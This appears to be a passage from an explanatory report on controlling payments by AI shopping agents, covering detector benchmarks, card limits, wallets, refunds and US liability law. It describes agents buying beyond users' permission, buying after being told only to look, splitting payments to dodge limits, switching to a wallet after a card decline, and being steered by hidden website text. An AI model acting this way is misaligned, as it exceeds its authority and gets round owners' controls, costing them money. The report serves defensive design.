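Overcharging was hard to detect because honest prices also changed. In the clean sessions, 14.6% of purchases cost over 15% more than the quote, while dishonest sellers added between 15% and 70%. To stay within the 10% review budget, the detector had to allow increases of up to 45%. Doubling the budget to 20% raised detection across all classes from 44% to 69%, but also meant reviewing more honest payments.

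Srivastava and Paul included the delivery of a cheaper version as a control because nothing in their data could reveal it. A high score on it would have pointed to a flaw in the benchmark.

The rates for individual classes have a margin of error of about ±19 percentage points. The 11% for excess velocity is four sessions out of 37, too few to show that the detectors beat chance there either.

Srivastava and Paul also tried garak, a widely used security scanner, on the four kinds of agent fault, and it caught none of them. They had set it to look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that make a model ignore its rules, not for faults such as an agent's plan to split a payment into three to avoid a limit. It did recognise a jailbreak when they supplied one.

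Both authors work for Gordon AI, which makes the detectors and another fraud-detection model, *acb guard session graph rf* (2026). The garak comparison calls for some caution because the company benefits if existing security tools look inadequate, though it has less reason to exaggerate the failures of its own detectors.

### Why a detector's score doesn't apply to a fixed rule

The detectors behind the 11% result had to work out what was unusual. A velocity cap simply refuses payments beyond a number the owner chose, so it could stop more than 11% of bursts. A category rule should likewise refuse most purchases outside the agent's field, unless the merchant has the wrong code.

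Fixed card rules could help with five of the eight classes at chance level only if the owner knows the right merchants or the exact price beforehand. They would do little to stop disguised services, unequal prices or a cheaper version of the product.

Detectors also do better when they know what the owner has allowed. In *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity*, Ogunsusi (2026) simulated a system that receives each agent's spending limit and permitted scope along with the payment data. It caught every purchase outside the permitted scope, but only 72% of cases in which someone had taken over or manipulated a legitimate agent. A compromised agent still has valid credentials and can stay within its scope. Ogunsusi, who works in fraud risk at American Express, used only artificial data, so these rates may not hold for real payments.

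The small size of the payments also limits what *Agentic Commerce Bench* can show about cards. The agents paid through x402, not by card, and their median payment was $0.007. Srivastava and Paul assume that a human review costs $1, which is 143 times as much. At that price, running the detectors on the test traffic would cost $138 to protect $18 of payments.

They put the break-even point at a median payment of about five cents, so a $1 review of a $340 flight is easy to justify. The reviewer would still need to see the travel date.

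Card checkouts might make some fraud easier to detect. Srivastava and Paul expect that software could compare a charge with the quote attached to the order, and the final amount with the authorized one. They don't estimate how much this would help because they have no data on agents that pay this way.

### Payments that don't use the card

Declining a card blocks only that method of payment. The agent may still be able to pay with store credit, a bank account or a digital wallet.

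*Who told the agent it could spend?* (Canton, 2026) explains how an agent can use a wallet to buy access to a software tool. The agent requests the tool, the service quotes a price, and the agent repeats the request with proof of a payment that the wallet has approved. This involves no card authorization, so the card's issuer cannot decline the purchase.

Mao and colleagues say x402 already has early adopters. They consider the Machine Payments Protocol, written by Stripe and the payments company Tempo, the most mature of the systems they reviewed.

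Wallets can also have controls. Circle, which issues USDC, lets owners set daily or monthly limits and list the wallet addresses an agent may pay. With Fireblocks' *x402 agent spending controls*, the agent never holds the keys that authorize payments. It has to ask Fireblocks to sign each payment, so the limits are enforced outside the agent's software, as they are with a card.

The card issuer and the wallet provider each count only the payments they process, so an agent with a $500 monthly limit on each can spend $1,000 a month. An owner who wants a $500 total has to split it between the two limits or keep a combined count in the agent's software.

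### Debts for usage already consumed

Many online services charge after the customer has used them. Suppose an agent starts a group of cloud servers at 8 p.m. on Friday, the servers cost $40 an hour, and nobody notices until 8 a.m. on Monday. The bill is $2,400. A $500 card limit would block the charge, but the company would still owe the money. The provider might also suspend the account, which could interrupt unrelated work.

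A card rule can't prevent this, because the provider asks for payment only after the agent has run up the cost. The overruns in Khan's catalogue were bills broadly of this kind, for using AI models.

Buying goods on invoice creates the same problem. If the agent accepts a supplier's 30-day payment terms, the company may owe the money before anyone uses the card.

The owner can reduce the risk by buying prepaid credit and switching off automatic top-ups. A $500 card limit then also limits usage, provided the service stops when the credit runs out. Mao and colleagues describe a similar option in the Machine Payments Protocol that lets an agent set money aside at the start of a session and sign vouchers against it as it uses the service. The amount set aside should therefore cap the bill.

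### Which gaps application-layer policy can fill

Software around the agent can catch many purchases that card rules would approve, because it can check the request, the basket and the product page.

| Problem | Possible check before payment | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date or item | Compare the booking or basket with the request | The request leaves out the detail |
| Inflated price | Compare the list price and other sellers' prices | No similar product is on sale |
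| Worse product delivered | Check the seller's past deliveries | The seller has no history, or changes its behaviour |
| Steering by a shop | Require a wider search and the full price | The agent misjudges the products it finds |
| Small purchases that add up | Track spending by purpose and ask whether it is still needed | The agent records the wrong purpose |
| Payment by another method | Route every payment method through one tool | The agent has login details for another method |
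| Debt for usage | Cap usage and reserve the expected cost first | The final cost is hard to predict |

The check on deliveries is the weakest, because the software can only estimate from past data what the seller will send. The other checks work best when the information they need exists before the agent pays.

Li and colleagues tested a remedy for steering in which the agent turned the user's request into a fixed list of requirements and preferences before browsing. Before buying, it could call a tool to justify its search and look for missing or conflicting facts. In the catalogue with 88 pages of results, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product in 12 of 15 attempts with this remedy, compared with 2 of 15 when the researchers put the same advice in the prompt instead.

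In the smaller shop, though, agents with the list and the tool took more than twice as long. The agent could also skip the tool, so it helps an agent choose better but wouldn't restrain a malfunctioning one. A business that needs a firm check should have its payment tool refuse any purchase that hasn't passed it.

Ordinary code is enough for some checks. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) compares the final basket with a list of products and quantities to find missing and unwanted items. An owner could write such a list for office supplies, but not for a request such as "find a birthday present for my sister".

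For less precise requests, the agent needs to recognize when it should ask a person. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) asked 15 people to imagine that an agent was shopping for them and to choose, for each of a range of possible purchases, whether it should buy automatically, confirm first or not buy. Sixteen models often went further than these people would have allowed. Some models bought even after reporting that important product information was missing.

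Shimizu and colleagues then trained a simple program on each person's own choices. After 30 to 40 examples, it predicted the person's other choices with a median score of 0.79 out of 1, better than any combination of prompt and model they tested. Training on clothes choices didn't carry over to hotels, so an owner might have to provide new examples for each kind of purchase. The participants were playing a role, and people may be more cautious with their own money.

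A simpler policy is to have the agent ask for approval before every nonrefundable purchase. Ed McLaughlin, Mastercard's president, told Umoh that "bringing humans back into the loop" was part of the company's approach, so that a person could still say no. For the Chicago flight, the confirmation should show the date on the airline's page beside the date in the original request. If it showed only "Austin to Chicago, $340", the employee would probably approve the purchase.

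## Does enforcement in two layers make a failure recoverable?

Every card rule allowed the Chicago flight booked for the wrong month, but software around the agent could have caught the error. An allowlist of merchant IDs could block an impostor shop that the software had accepted because of its familiar name. Using both layers should therefore stop more bad purchases than using either alone. A stronger claim is that together they make an agent's failures recoverable, so its owner can let it buy without checking each purchase.

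A failure is recoverable if it meets four conditions:

- Bounded loss: the owner knows the most it can cost.
- Notice: someone finds out in time to act.
- Return of the money: the owner can get back what the agent spent.
- Resumption: the agent or a person can still finish the task.

When an agent books an employee's hotel room for the wrong night, the mistake is recoverable if the agent's owner notices that evening, cancels for free and books the right night. If the hotel is full by then, the owner gets the money back, but the employee has no room.

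The argument for two layers has four premises:

1. The layers fail separately, so few bad purchases get past both.
2. When one does, the card's limits keep the loss bounded.
3. A decline or an alert reaches a person in time, and the agent stops instead of looking for another way to pay.
4. The owner can reverse the payment.

Even if all four are true, the owner may be unable to finish the task because the room, ticket or price is no longer available.

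### How often both layers miss

Suppose the application misses 1 bad purchase in 20 and the card rule misses 1 in 10. If the misses are unrelated, then out of 1,000 bad purchases, the application lets through 50 and the card rule lets through 5 of those.

This calculation assumes that the card rule does as well on the purchases the application missed as it does on the rest. The general formula makes no such assumption:

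Chance that both miss = chance that the application misses × chance that the card rule misses a purchase the application has missed

If a shared cause makes the card rule miss half of those 50 purchases, 25 of the 1,000 get past both layers, five times as many as without the shared cause.

Testing the card rule alone might not reveal the problem. If the rule missed those 25 purchases and another 75 of the 950 that the application caught, it would miss 100 of the 1,000, which is still 1 in 10.

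These rates are only illustrative, but shared causes of failure are easy to find. A card rule can pass the four tests of independence described earlier and still share a cause of failure with the payment tool, because those tests cover the agent's influence over the rule, not the owner's mistakes. If an employee types $3,500 instead of $350 into a form that sets both the tool's ceiling and the card's, both ceilings will be ten times too high. If the employee copies a supplier's details from a forged invoice, both the tool and the allowlist will allow payments to the forger.

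A card rule that catches half of the bad purchases that the application misses will halve the number that go through, so an imperfect second layer is worth having. It can't stop purchases that satisfy every card rule, so the combined miss rate for those stays at 1 in 20.

The owner can reduce shared causes of failure by having a second person set the card's limits from the original contract or approval. To measure how often both layers fail together, the owner can test them on the same bad purchases and count how many get past both. This takes many tests. If none of 600 got through, the owner could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1 in 200, provided the tests resembled real mistakes.

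### What keeps the loss bounded

A limit enforced by the issuer is firmer than an instruction to the person or agent using the card, in law as well as in software. *Stieger v. Chevy Chase Sav. Bank, FSB* (District of Columbia Court of Appeals, 1995), a case about a borrowed credit card, cites several rulings on this point. In one, a cardholder had told a business associate to spend no more than $500, but the court still held the cardholder responsible for the associate's charges. In another, a company had to pay $27,000 that an employee had charged. The judges in *Stieger* added that the cardholder could have reduced his exposure by asking the bank to lower his credit limit.

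But a card limit doesn't cap everything an agent can cost its owner. The exposure formula for spend limits has no ceiling for forced charges, and it leaves out wallets, money owed for usage and knock-on costs. For example, the $340 ticket for the wrong month could force the company to pay $900 for a last-minute seat in March.

The owner can deal with most of this by giving the agent a separate card with a lifetime limit, funding it from a small balance and removing every other way to pay. These steps cap what the agent can spend on purchases, but no card setting can cap the knock-on costs, because those depend on what the purchase was for.

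### Whether a person finds out in time

A bad purchase that breaks a card rule is declined, and a business can turn the decline into an alert. A bad purchase that satisfies every rule is approved like any other, so an owner who receives alerts only for declines would not have heard about the eggs or the Chicago flight. Fowler learned about his eggs because his credit card app told him about a purchase the issuer had approved.

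If every purchase triggers an alert, an owner who receives 40 a day will probably stop reading them closely. The owner could instead ask for alerts only when a purchase is large, nonrefundable or from a new seller. The card's issuer can't see whether a purchase is refundable, so the agent's software has to send the alerts for nonrefundable purchases.

The alert also has to reach the right person. In its guide to agent cards, Stripe advises businesses to decline a suspicious payment and flag it "with the agent or a human reviewer". If only the agent receives the flag, no person knows about the problem. Stripe also suggests that agents scan recent transactions and freeze a card when something looks unusual. An agent that reviews its own purchases may repeat the misunderstanding that caused them. A separate monitoring agent would be safer, particularly if it can freeze cards but only a person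 can unfreeze them.

The remedies left after a failure depend on how soon someone notices it. If an agent places an order at 6 p.m. on Friday and the merchant collects the money overnight, an employee who reads the alert on Monday is too late to cancel the payment and has to ask for a refund.

Some systems pause the purchase instead of relying on an alert afterwards. A customer who asks an agent to book a holiday for under $3,000 has approved a budget but not every choice the agent makes, as PYMNTS's *Legal Context Protocol Logs the Terms AI Agents Accept* (2026) points out. The Legal Context Protocol, an open standard introduced in September 2026, records the terms an agent accepts before it buys and halts higher-risk choices until a person approves them. A pause is most valuable for a nonrefundable purchase, because an alert a minute later may be too late.

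The weakest part of the premise is the last, that the agent stops after a decline, because an agent told to complete an order may try another way to pay. It is unclear how often agents do this, but a payment tool that handles every method can refuse any further payment for that order. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a guide from the law firm Goodwin, recommends a similar check, requiring the user to confirm a switch to a new payment method. It also recommends that when a user withdraws an agent's authority, the withdrawal take effect before the next purchase.

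### Voids, refunds and disputes

An owner who notices a bad purchase can try to reverse it in three ways.

A void cancels an approved payment before the merchant collects the money. It is the cleanest remedy because the owner never pays. But merchants often collect at least once a day, so the owner may have only a few hours. A shop that charges the card when it ships the goods leaves more time.

A refund returns money the merchant has already collected. The merchant's returns policy usually determines whether the owner gets all of it, part of it or store credit. Once a US credit card issuer receives notice of a refund to a consumer, it must credit the account as of a date within three business days, according to *Comment for 1026.12*, the official commentary on the credit card rules from the US regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB).

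In a dispute, the cardholder asks the issuer to take the money back even if the merchant objects. The issuer usually reimburses the cardholder first and then tries to recover the money from the merchant's acquirer, which passes the loss to the merchant. *The Next AI Frontier*, an analysis by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that a merchant facing a claim of unauthorized use can avoid the loss by proving that the customer authorized the payment.

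The owner needs grounds for a dispute beyond disappointment with the purchase. In PYMNTS's *AI Changes Commerce. Visa Wants Trust to Scale With It* (2026), an ebook produced with Visa, the Visa executive Andrew Torre imagines an agent buying his daughter trainers that are far too big and in the wrong colours. He says a shopper would expect an easy way to reverse the purchase. The shopper has a strong case if the shop sent the wrong pair, but if the agent ordered the wrong pair, the shop filled the order correctly and the shopper may have to rely on its returns policy.

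US consumer credit card law lets a cardholder who can't settle a problem with the merchant raise the same claim against the issuer. But the claim must be valid against the merchant, so this probably wouldn't help with a flight that the airline sold exactly as the agent requested. The claim also can't exceed what the cardholder still owes on that purchase when they first complain, so someone who pays their card bill automatically could lose this option before noticing the mistake.

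A cardholder who has paid the bill can still make a billing-error claim, which is a separate procedure. They generally have 60 days from the first statement showing the charge to make the claim in writing. According to Goodwin, a consumer can use the credit card rules to dispute goods that they did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. Someone who just dislikes what the agent chose could claim the goods were "not accepted". Goodwin warns merchants about this because they bear the loss in practice and can face penalties if too many customers dispute charges.

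### When an authorized agent buys the wrong thing

An owner might also argue that the purchase was unauthorized because the agent ignored its instructions. US credit and debit card rules make this argument difficult.

Under the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who gives someone a debit card and permission to use it is "fully liable" if that person exceeds the permission. This liability lasts until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make payments. The result is the same under the credit card commentary, and both use the example of a family member or co-worker.

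The debit rule can seem harsh even between people. BankersOnline's *Bank Obligation/Liability Charges Under Reg E* answers a question about a mother who gave her daughter her card details only to pay legal fees. The daughter also used them to bail her boyfriend out of jail. According to the answer, the bank did not have to repay the mother for the bail.

In the *Stieger* case, Paul Stieger lent his Visa credit card to a woman for a car rental and a hotel on a business trip, and she also used it for other purchases. Stieger disputed 15 charges. The court held him liable for the 13 on which her signature matched the one on the card, which she had signed as "P. Stieger", but not for the two she had signed with her own name. In a separate case, he won a $3,200 judgment against her but collected only $750.

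Stieger testified that he had also written to the car rental company and the hotel to limit what she could charge. The court accepted that such letters would cap his liability if the companies had them when they took the card, but he could produce only the letter to the car rental company. A limit could therefore protect him only if the merchant knew about it. By analogy, a $350 ceiling in an agent's prompt would give the agent's owner little protection in a dispute. A ceiling in a signed mandate that the merchant receives with the payment might give more.

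One judge dissented, arguing that a borrower's apparent authority must come from the cardholder's actions, not from the borrower's forged signature. It is also uncertain how far the analogy extends. When Davis Wright Tremaine published its analysis, soon after Google announced AP2, courts had not yet applied these principles to autonomous AI.

The rules also don't directly address giving a card to an AI agent. They refer to giving a card to a "person", which the debit rules define as a natural person or an organization, and an AI agent is neither. A bank could argue that the customer gave the card to the company that provides the agent or, if the customer runs the agent on their own computer, that the customer made the payment. Either argument would leave the customer liable.

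Banks have started to address requests from AI tools in their terms. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement*, which took effect on 24 November 2026, lets the bank treat a request from a customer's third-party AI tool as if it came directly from the customer. The agreement covers the bank's online and mobile services, not every card purchase.

Fraud can change the result. A debit payment is unauthorized if the person who made it obtained the card details from the consumer through fraud or robbery. The credit card commentary also includes someone who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud. If hidden text on a website leads an agent to reveal its card number to a thief, who then uses it, the owner should have a good claim. The claim is weaker if the text leads the agent itself to buy an overpriced product, especially with a debit card.

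### Credit cards, debit cards and business cards

The two kinds of consumer card differ more in what else the owner can dispute, and in who holds the money during the investigation.

| Situation | US consumer credit card | US consumer debit card |
|---|---|---|
| An agent with permission to use the card exceeds its instructions | The owner is probably liable until the owner tells the issuer to stop | The owner is probably liable until the owner tells the bank to stop |
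| Someone with no permission uses the card | The owner pays at most $50, and nothing if the person used only the card details online | The owner typically pays at most $500 |
| The owner did not accept the goods, or they were not as agreed | The owner can dispute the charge under federal rules | Federal debit rules give no similar right, though card network rules may help |
| The investigation takes time | The issuer can't collect the disputed amount until it has investigated | The money has already left the account, but the bank may have to return it temporarily |

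Many issuers and the card networks promise to waive the owner's share of unauthorized charges, but those promises don't apply if the issuer decides that the owner authorized the agent.

A debit cardholder should report an error within 60 days of the statement that shows it. *Regulation E error resolution misconceptions and common errors*, written for banks by the consultancy Wipfli, explains that a bank can't reject a later claim just because it is late, but doesn't have to follow the usual timetable or provide temporary credit.

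If the claim is on time, the bank normally has 10 business days to investigate, or 20 for a new account. *Error Resolution Under Regulation E*, in the Federal Reserve publication *Consumer Compliance Outlook*, says that a bank that needs longer must generally credit the disputed money in the meantime, with any interest. The bank can take the credit back if it finds no error. An agent's wrong purchase may not count as an error if the owner authorized the agent and the merchant charged the agreed price.

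The law firm FBT Gibbons illustrates the gap with a consumer who asks an agent to buy a replacement filter, and the agent buys the wrong one at twice the price. The consumer gave the agent access and described the general task, so the payment is probably authorized, and the debit rules offer no remedy. The firm calls such purchases "misauthorized" and says that the CFPB has not addressed them directly.

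Companies have fewer protections than consumers. The debit rules cover only accounts held mainly for personal, family or household purposes. The limit on liability for unauthorized credit card use applies to business cards, but an issuer can agree on higher liability with a business that gives cards to ten or more employees. The consumer rights to dispute goods don't apply to business cards. Most agent cards launched in 2026 are for businesses, so their owners depend mainly on the merchant's returns policy, the card network's dispute rules and their contract with the card provider, including any deadline for disputes, such as Stripe's 110 days.

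An owner can still limit future losses by telling the issuer that the agent no longer has permission. Freezing the card is usually better, because it also stops most new payments. Neither step reverses a purchase that has already gone through.

### What American Express promises

The cover that American Express plans for agents' errors, called Agent Purchase Protection, addresses the case that these rules handle worst, in which the agent had permission to buy but bought the wrong thing. Besides a registered agent and an authenticated purchase request, the terms that American Express has published require the following:

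- The card is a US credit card that American Express issued.
- The agent uses American Express's developer kit.
- The purchase deviates from the authenticated request.
- The customer has first tried to return the purchase, where that is possible.

The protection would cover the full price and other reasonable charges that result directly from the mistake. If a customer had approved a flight on 12 March and the agent booked 12 April, the difference would be clear from the record. The customer could probably recover the $340 and perhaps some of the cost of replacing the ticket.

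The protection is much less certain when the request is vague. American Express says it may refuse claims that depend on subjective words such as "best" and "really nice". A customer who asked for the best laptop and received a mediocre one might get nothing, even if a shop's sales techniques had steered the agent to it. Customers are therefore better protected when they state the date, model or price limit precisely. American Express also reserves the right to change the terms at any time.

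### Who should pay

In November 2026, speakers at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, discussed who should bear the loss when an agent exceeds its instructions. A New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should pay (PYMNTS, *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions*, 2026). On 2 December, members of the House of Representatives asked industry witnesses the same question. FIS, a payment technology company, told them to look to existing payment rules (PYMNTS, *FIS and Adyen Press Congress on AI Liability and Scam Warnings*, 2026).

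Existing rules usually leave the loss with the owner, or with the merchant when a consumer successfully disputes goods bought with a credit card. The court in *Stieger* justified leaving the loss with the cardholder by saying that the cardholder was in the best position to control how others used the card. That reasoning applies better to an owner who could have set a limit and didn't than to one whose agent ignored a clear instruction because of a software fault, since only the provider can test and repair the software.

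If the provider had to pay for every disputed purchase, customers could blame the agent for purchases they later regretted, and providers might raise prices or refuse to let agents buy anything expensive. It is also often unclear whether an agent exceeded its authority. In Goodwin's example, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every stated requirement but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The traveller never asked for a longer connection, but would reasonably expect the ticket to be usable.

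According to Goodwin, payment law doesn't settle disputes between a user and an agent's provider. Courts would have to decide each case from what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist. A sensible division would make the provider responsible when the agent breaks a recorded instruction and the user responsible for choices the instruction left open, though the connecting flight would still be a hard case.

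Any such division needs good records. In the case of the shirt that an agent bought after its user told it only to look, Fortune notes that the retailer, the AI provider and the payment service could each produce an accurate record. The retailer's would show an order from the customer's account and the provider's would show the instruction not to buy, but nothing would link the charge to the task. In September 2026, six banks called for agent purchases to carry an auditable record of the customer's request (PYMNTS, *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome*, 2026).

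The AI AGENT Act, a Senate bill that Mark Warner introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of what they do. According to Fortune, it would not expressly require records that connect the user's request to the final payment across companies.

A better record doesn't always help the owner. Suppose an agent books a flight for the wrong date. If the owner signed an instruction for only "a flight to Chicago for up to $350", the airline can use it to show that the owner authorized the ticket. If the instruction also included the date, the owner can use it to show that the agent made a mistake.

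### Payments that are final once they settle

These remedies apply only if the agent paid by card. Payments through x402 settle instantly, and FBT Gibbons notes that the payer has no right to a reversal or chargeback. The seller can choose to return the money, but a fraudulent seller won't. Some companies that issue digital currencies can freeze or undo a transfer, but usually only after a request from a court or government authority, which is little help to someone whose agent bought the wrong data service.

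Bank transfers can be almost as final. Under US state law on wires and commercial payment orders, a bank and its customer can agree on a reasonable security procedure. Goodwin explains that if the bank follows it in good faith, the customer is generally bound by the payment even if nobody authorized it. An agent with the company's credentials could pass that procedure and send money to the wrong supplier.

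An owner is therefore most likely to be able to reverse a payment when the agent bought refundable goods by card. Reversal is less likely when an unwanted purchase was delivered correctly, and owners usually can't reverse digital currency payments or wires. An owner who lets an agent make irreversible payments should set much lower limits on them or require a person to approve each one.

### One agent's bad day

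Suppose a company asks its agent to buy one $80 toner cartridge and one $300 office chair, and to book a flight for 12 March. The agent has a company card and a digital currency wallet.

The application layer is a payment tool that compares the seller's name and the travel date with the request. It reports blocked purchases to an employee. After a decline, it refuses further payment for that order by any method. Its one flaw is that it records an order only after the shop's confirmation page has loaded.

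The card layer has a $350 limit per authorization, an allowlist of merchant IDs and a cap of three payments an hour. The employee receives a notice of each decline and reads all messages at 4 p.m.

At 9 a.m., the agent orders the toner, but the confirmation page times out. The agent retries every minute, up to 20 attempts in total. The payment tool has no record of the earlier orders, so it allows each one. Without the card layer, the company buys 19 unwanted cartridges for $1,520. The card's velocity cap allows only three orders, so the company buys two unwanted cartridges for $160.

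At 11 a.m., the agent finds the chair at an impostor shop that uses an approved supplier's name. The payment tool accepts the name, but the allowlist rejects the shop's unfamiliar merchant ID. After the decline, the agent tries to pay the impostor $300 from the wallet. The payment tool blocks this payment, which would go through without it.

The agent chooses a $340 nonrefundable ticket for 12 April, which is the wrong date. The purchase passes every card rule, but the payment tool detects the error and blocks the payment.

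| | Neither layer | Application only | Card only | Both layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted toner | $1,520 | $1,520 | $160 | $160 |
| Chair that never arrives | $300 by card | $300 by card | $300 from the wallet | $0 |
| Flight in the wrong month | $340 | $0 | $340 | $0 |
| Total unwanted spending | $2,160 | $1,820 | $800 | $160 |
| Final loss | $492 | $152 | $640 | $0 |

The final loss depends on what the company can reverse. The toner supplier charges the card when it ships the order, at 5 p.m. With the card layer, the employee sees the decline notices and cancels the two extra orders at 4 p.m., and the supplier voids both payments. Without the card layer, nobody notices until 19 extra cartridges arrive, and the supplier charges $8 to take back each one, a total of $152.

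If the agent paid for the chair by card, the company wins its dispute because the chair never arrived. It can't recover the payment made from the wallet. Nobody notices the wrong flight for a week, and the airline refuses a refund.

The card layer alone reduces unwanted spending by $1,360 but leaves the company $148 worse off than having no layers, because the decline led the agent to switch from a payment the company could dispute to one it couldn't. Without the wallet, the final loss with only the card layer would be $340. The comparison also assumes that the company wins the dispute. If it lost, the loss with neither layer would rise to $792, and the company would be better off with the card layer alone.

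With both layers, the company loses only staff time, and the employee can still order the chair and book the right flight. This works because the agent can reach the wallet only through the payment tool. If the agent held the wallet's keys, it could pay the impostor directly, and the company would lose $300 despite having both layers.
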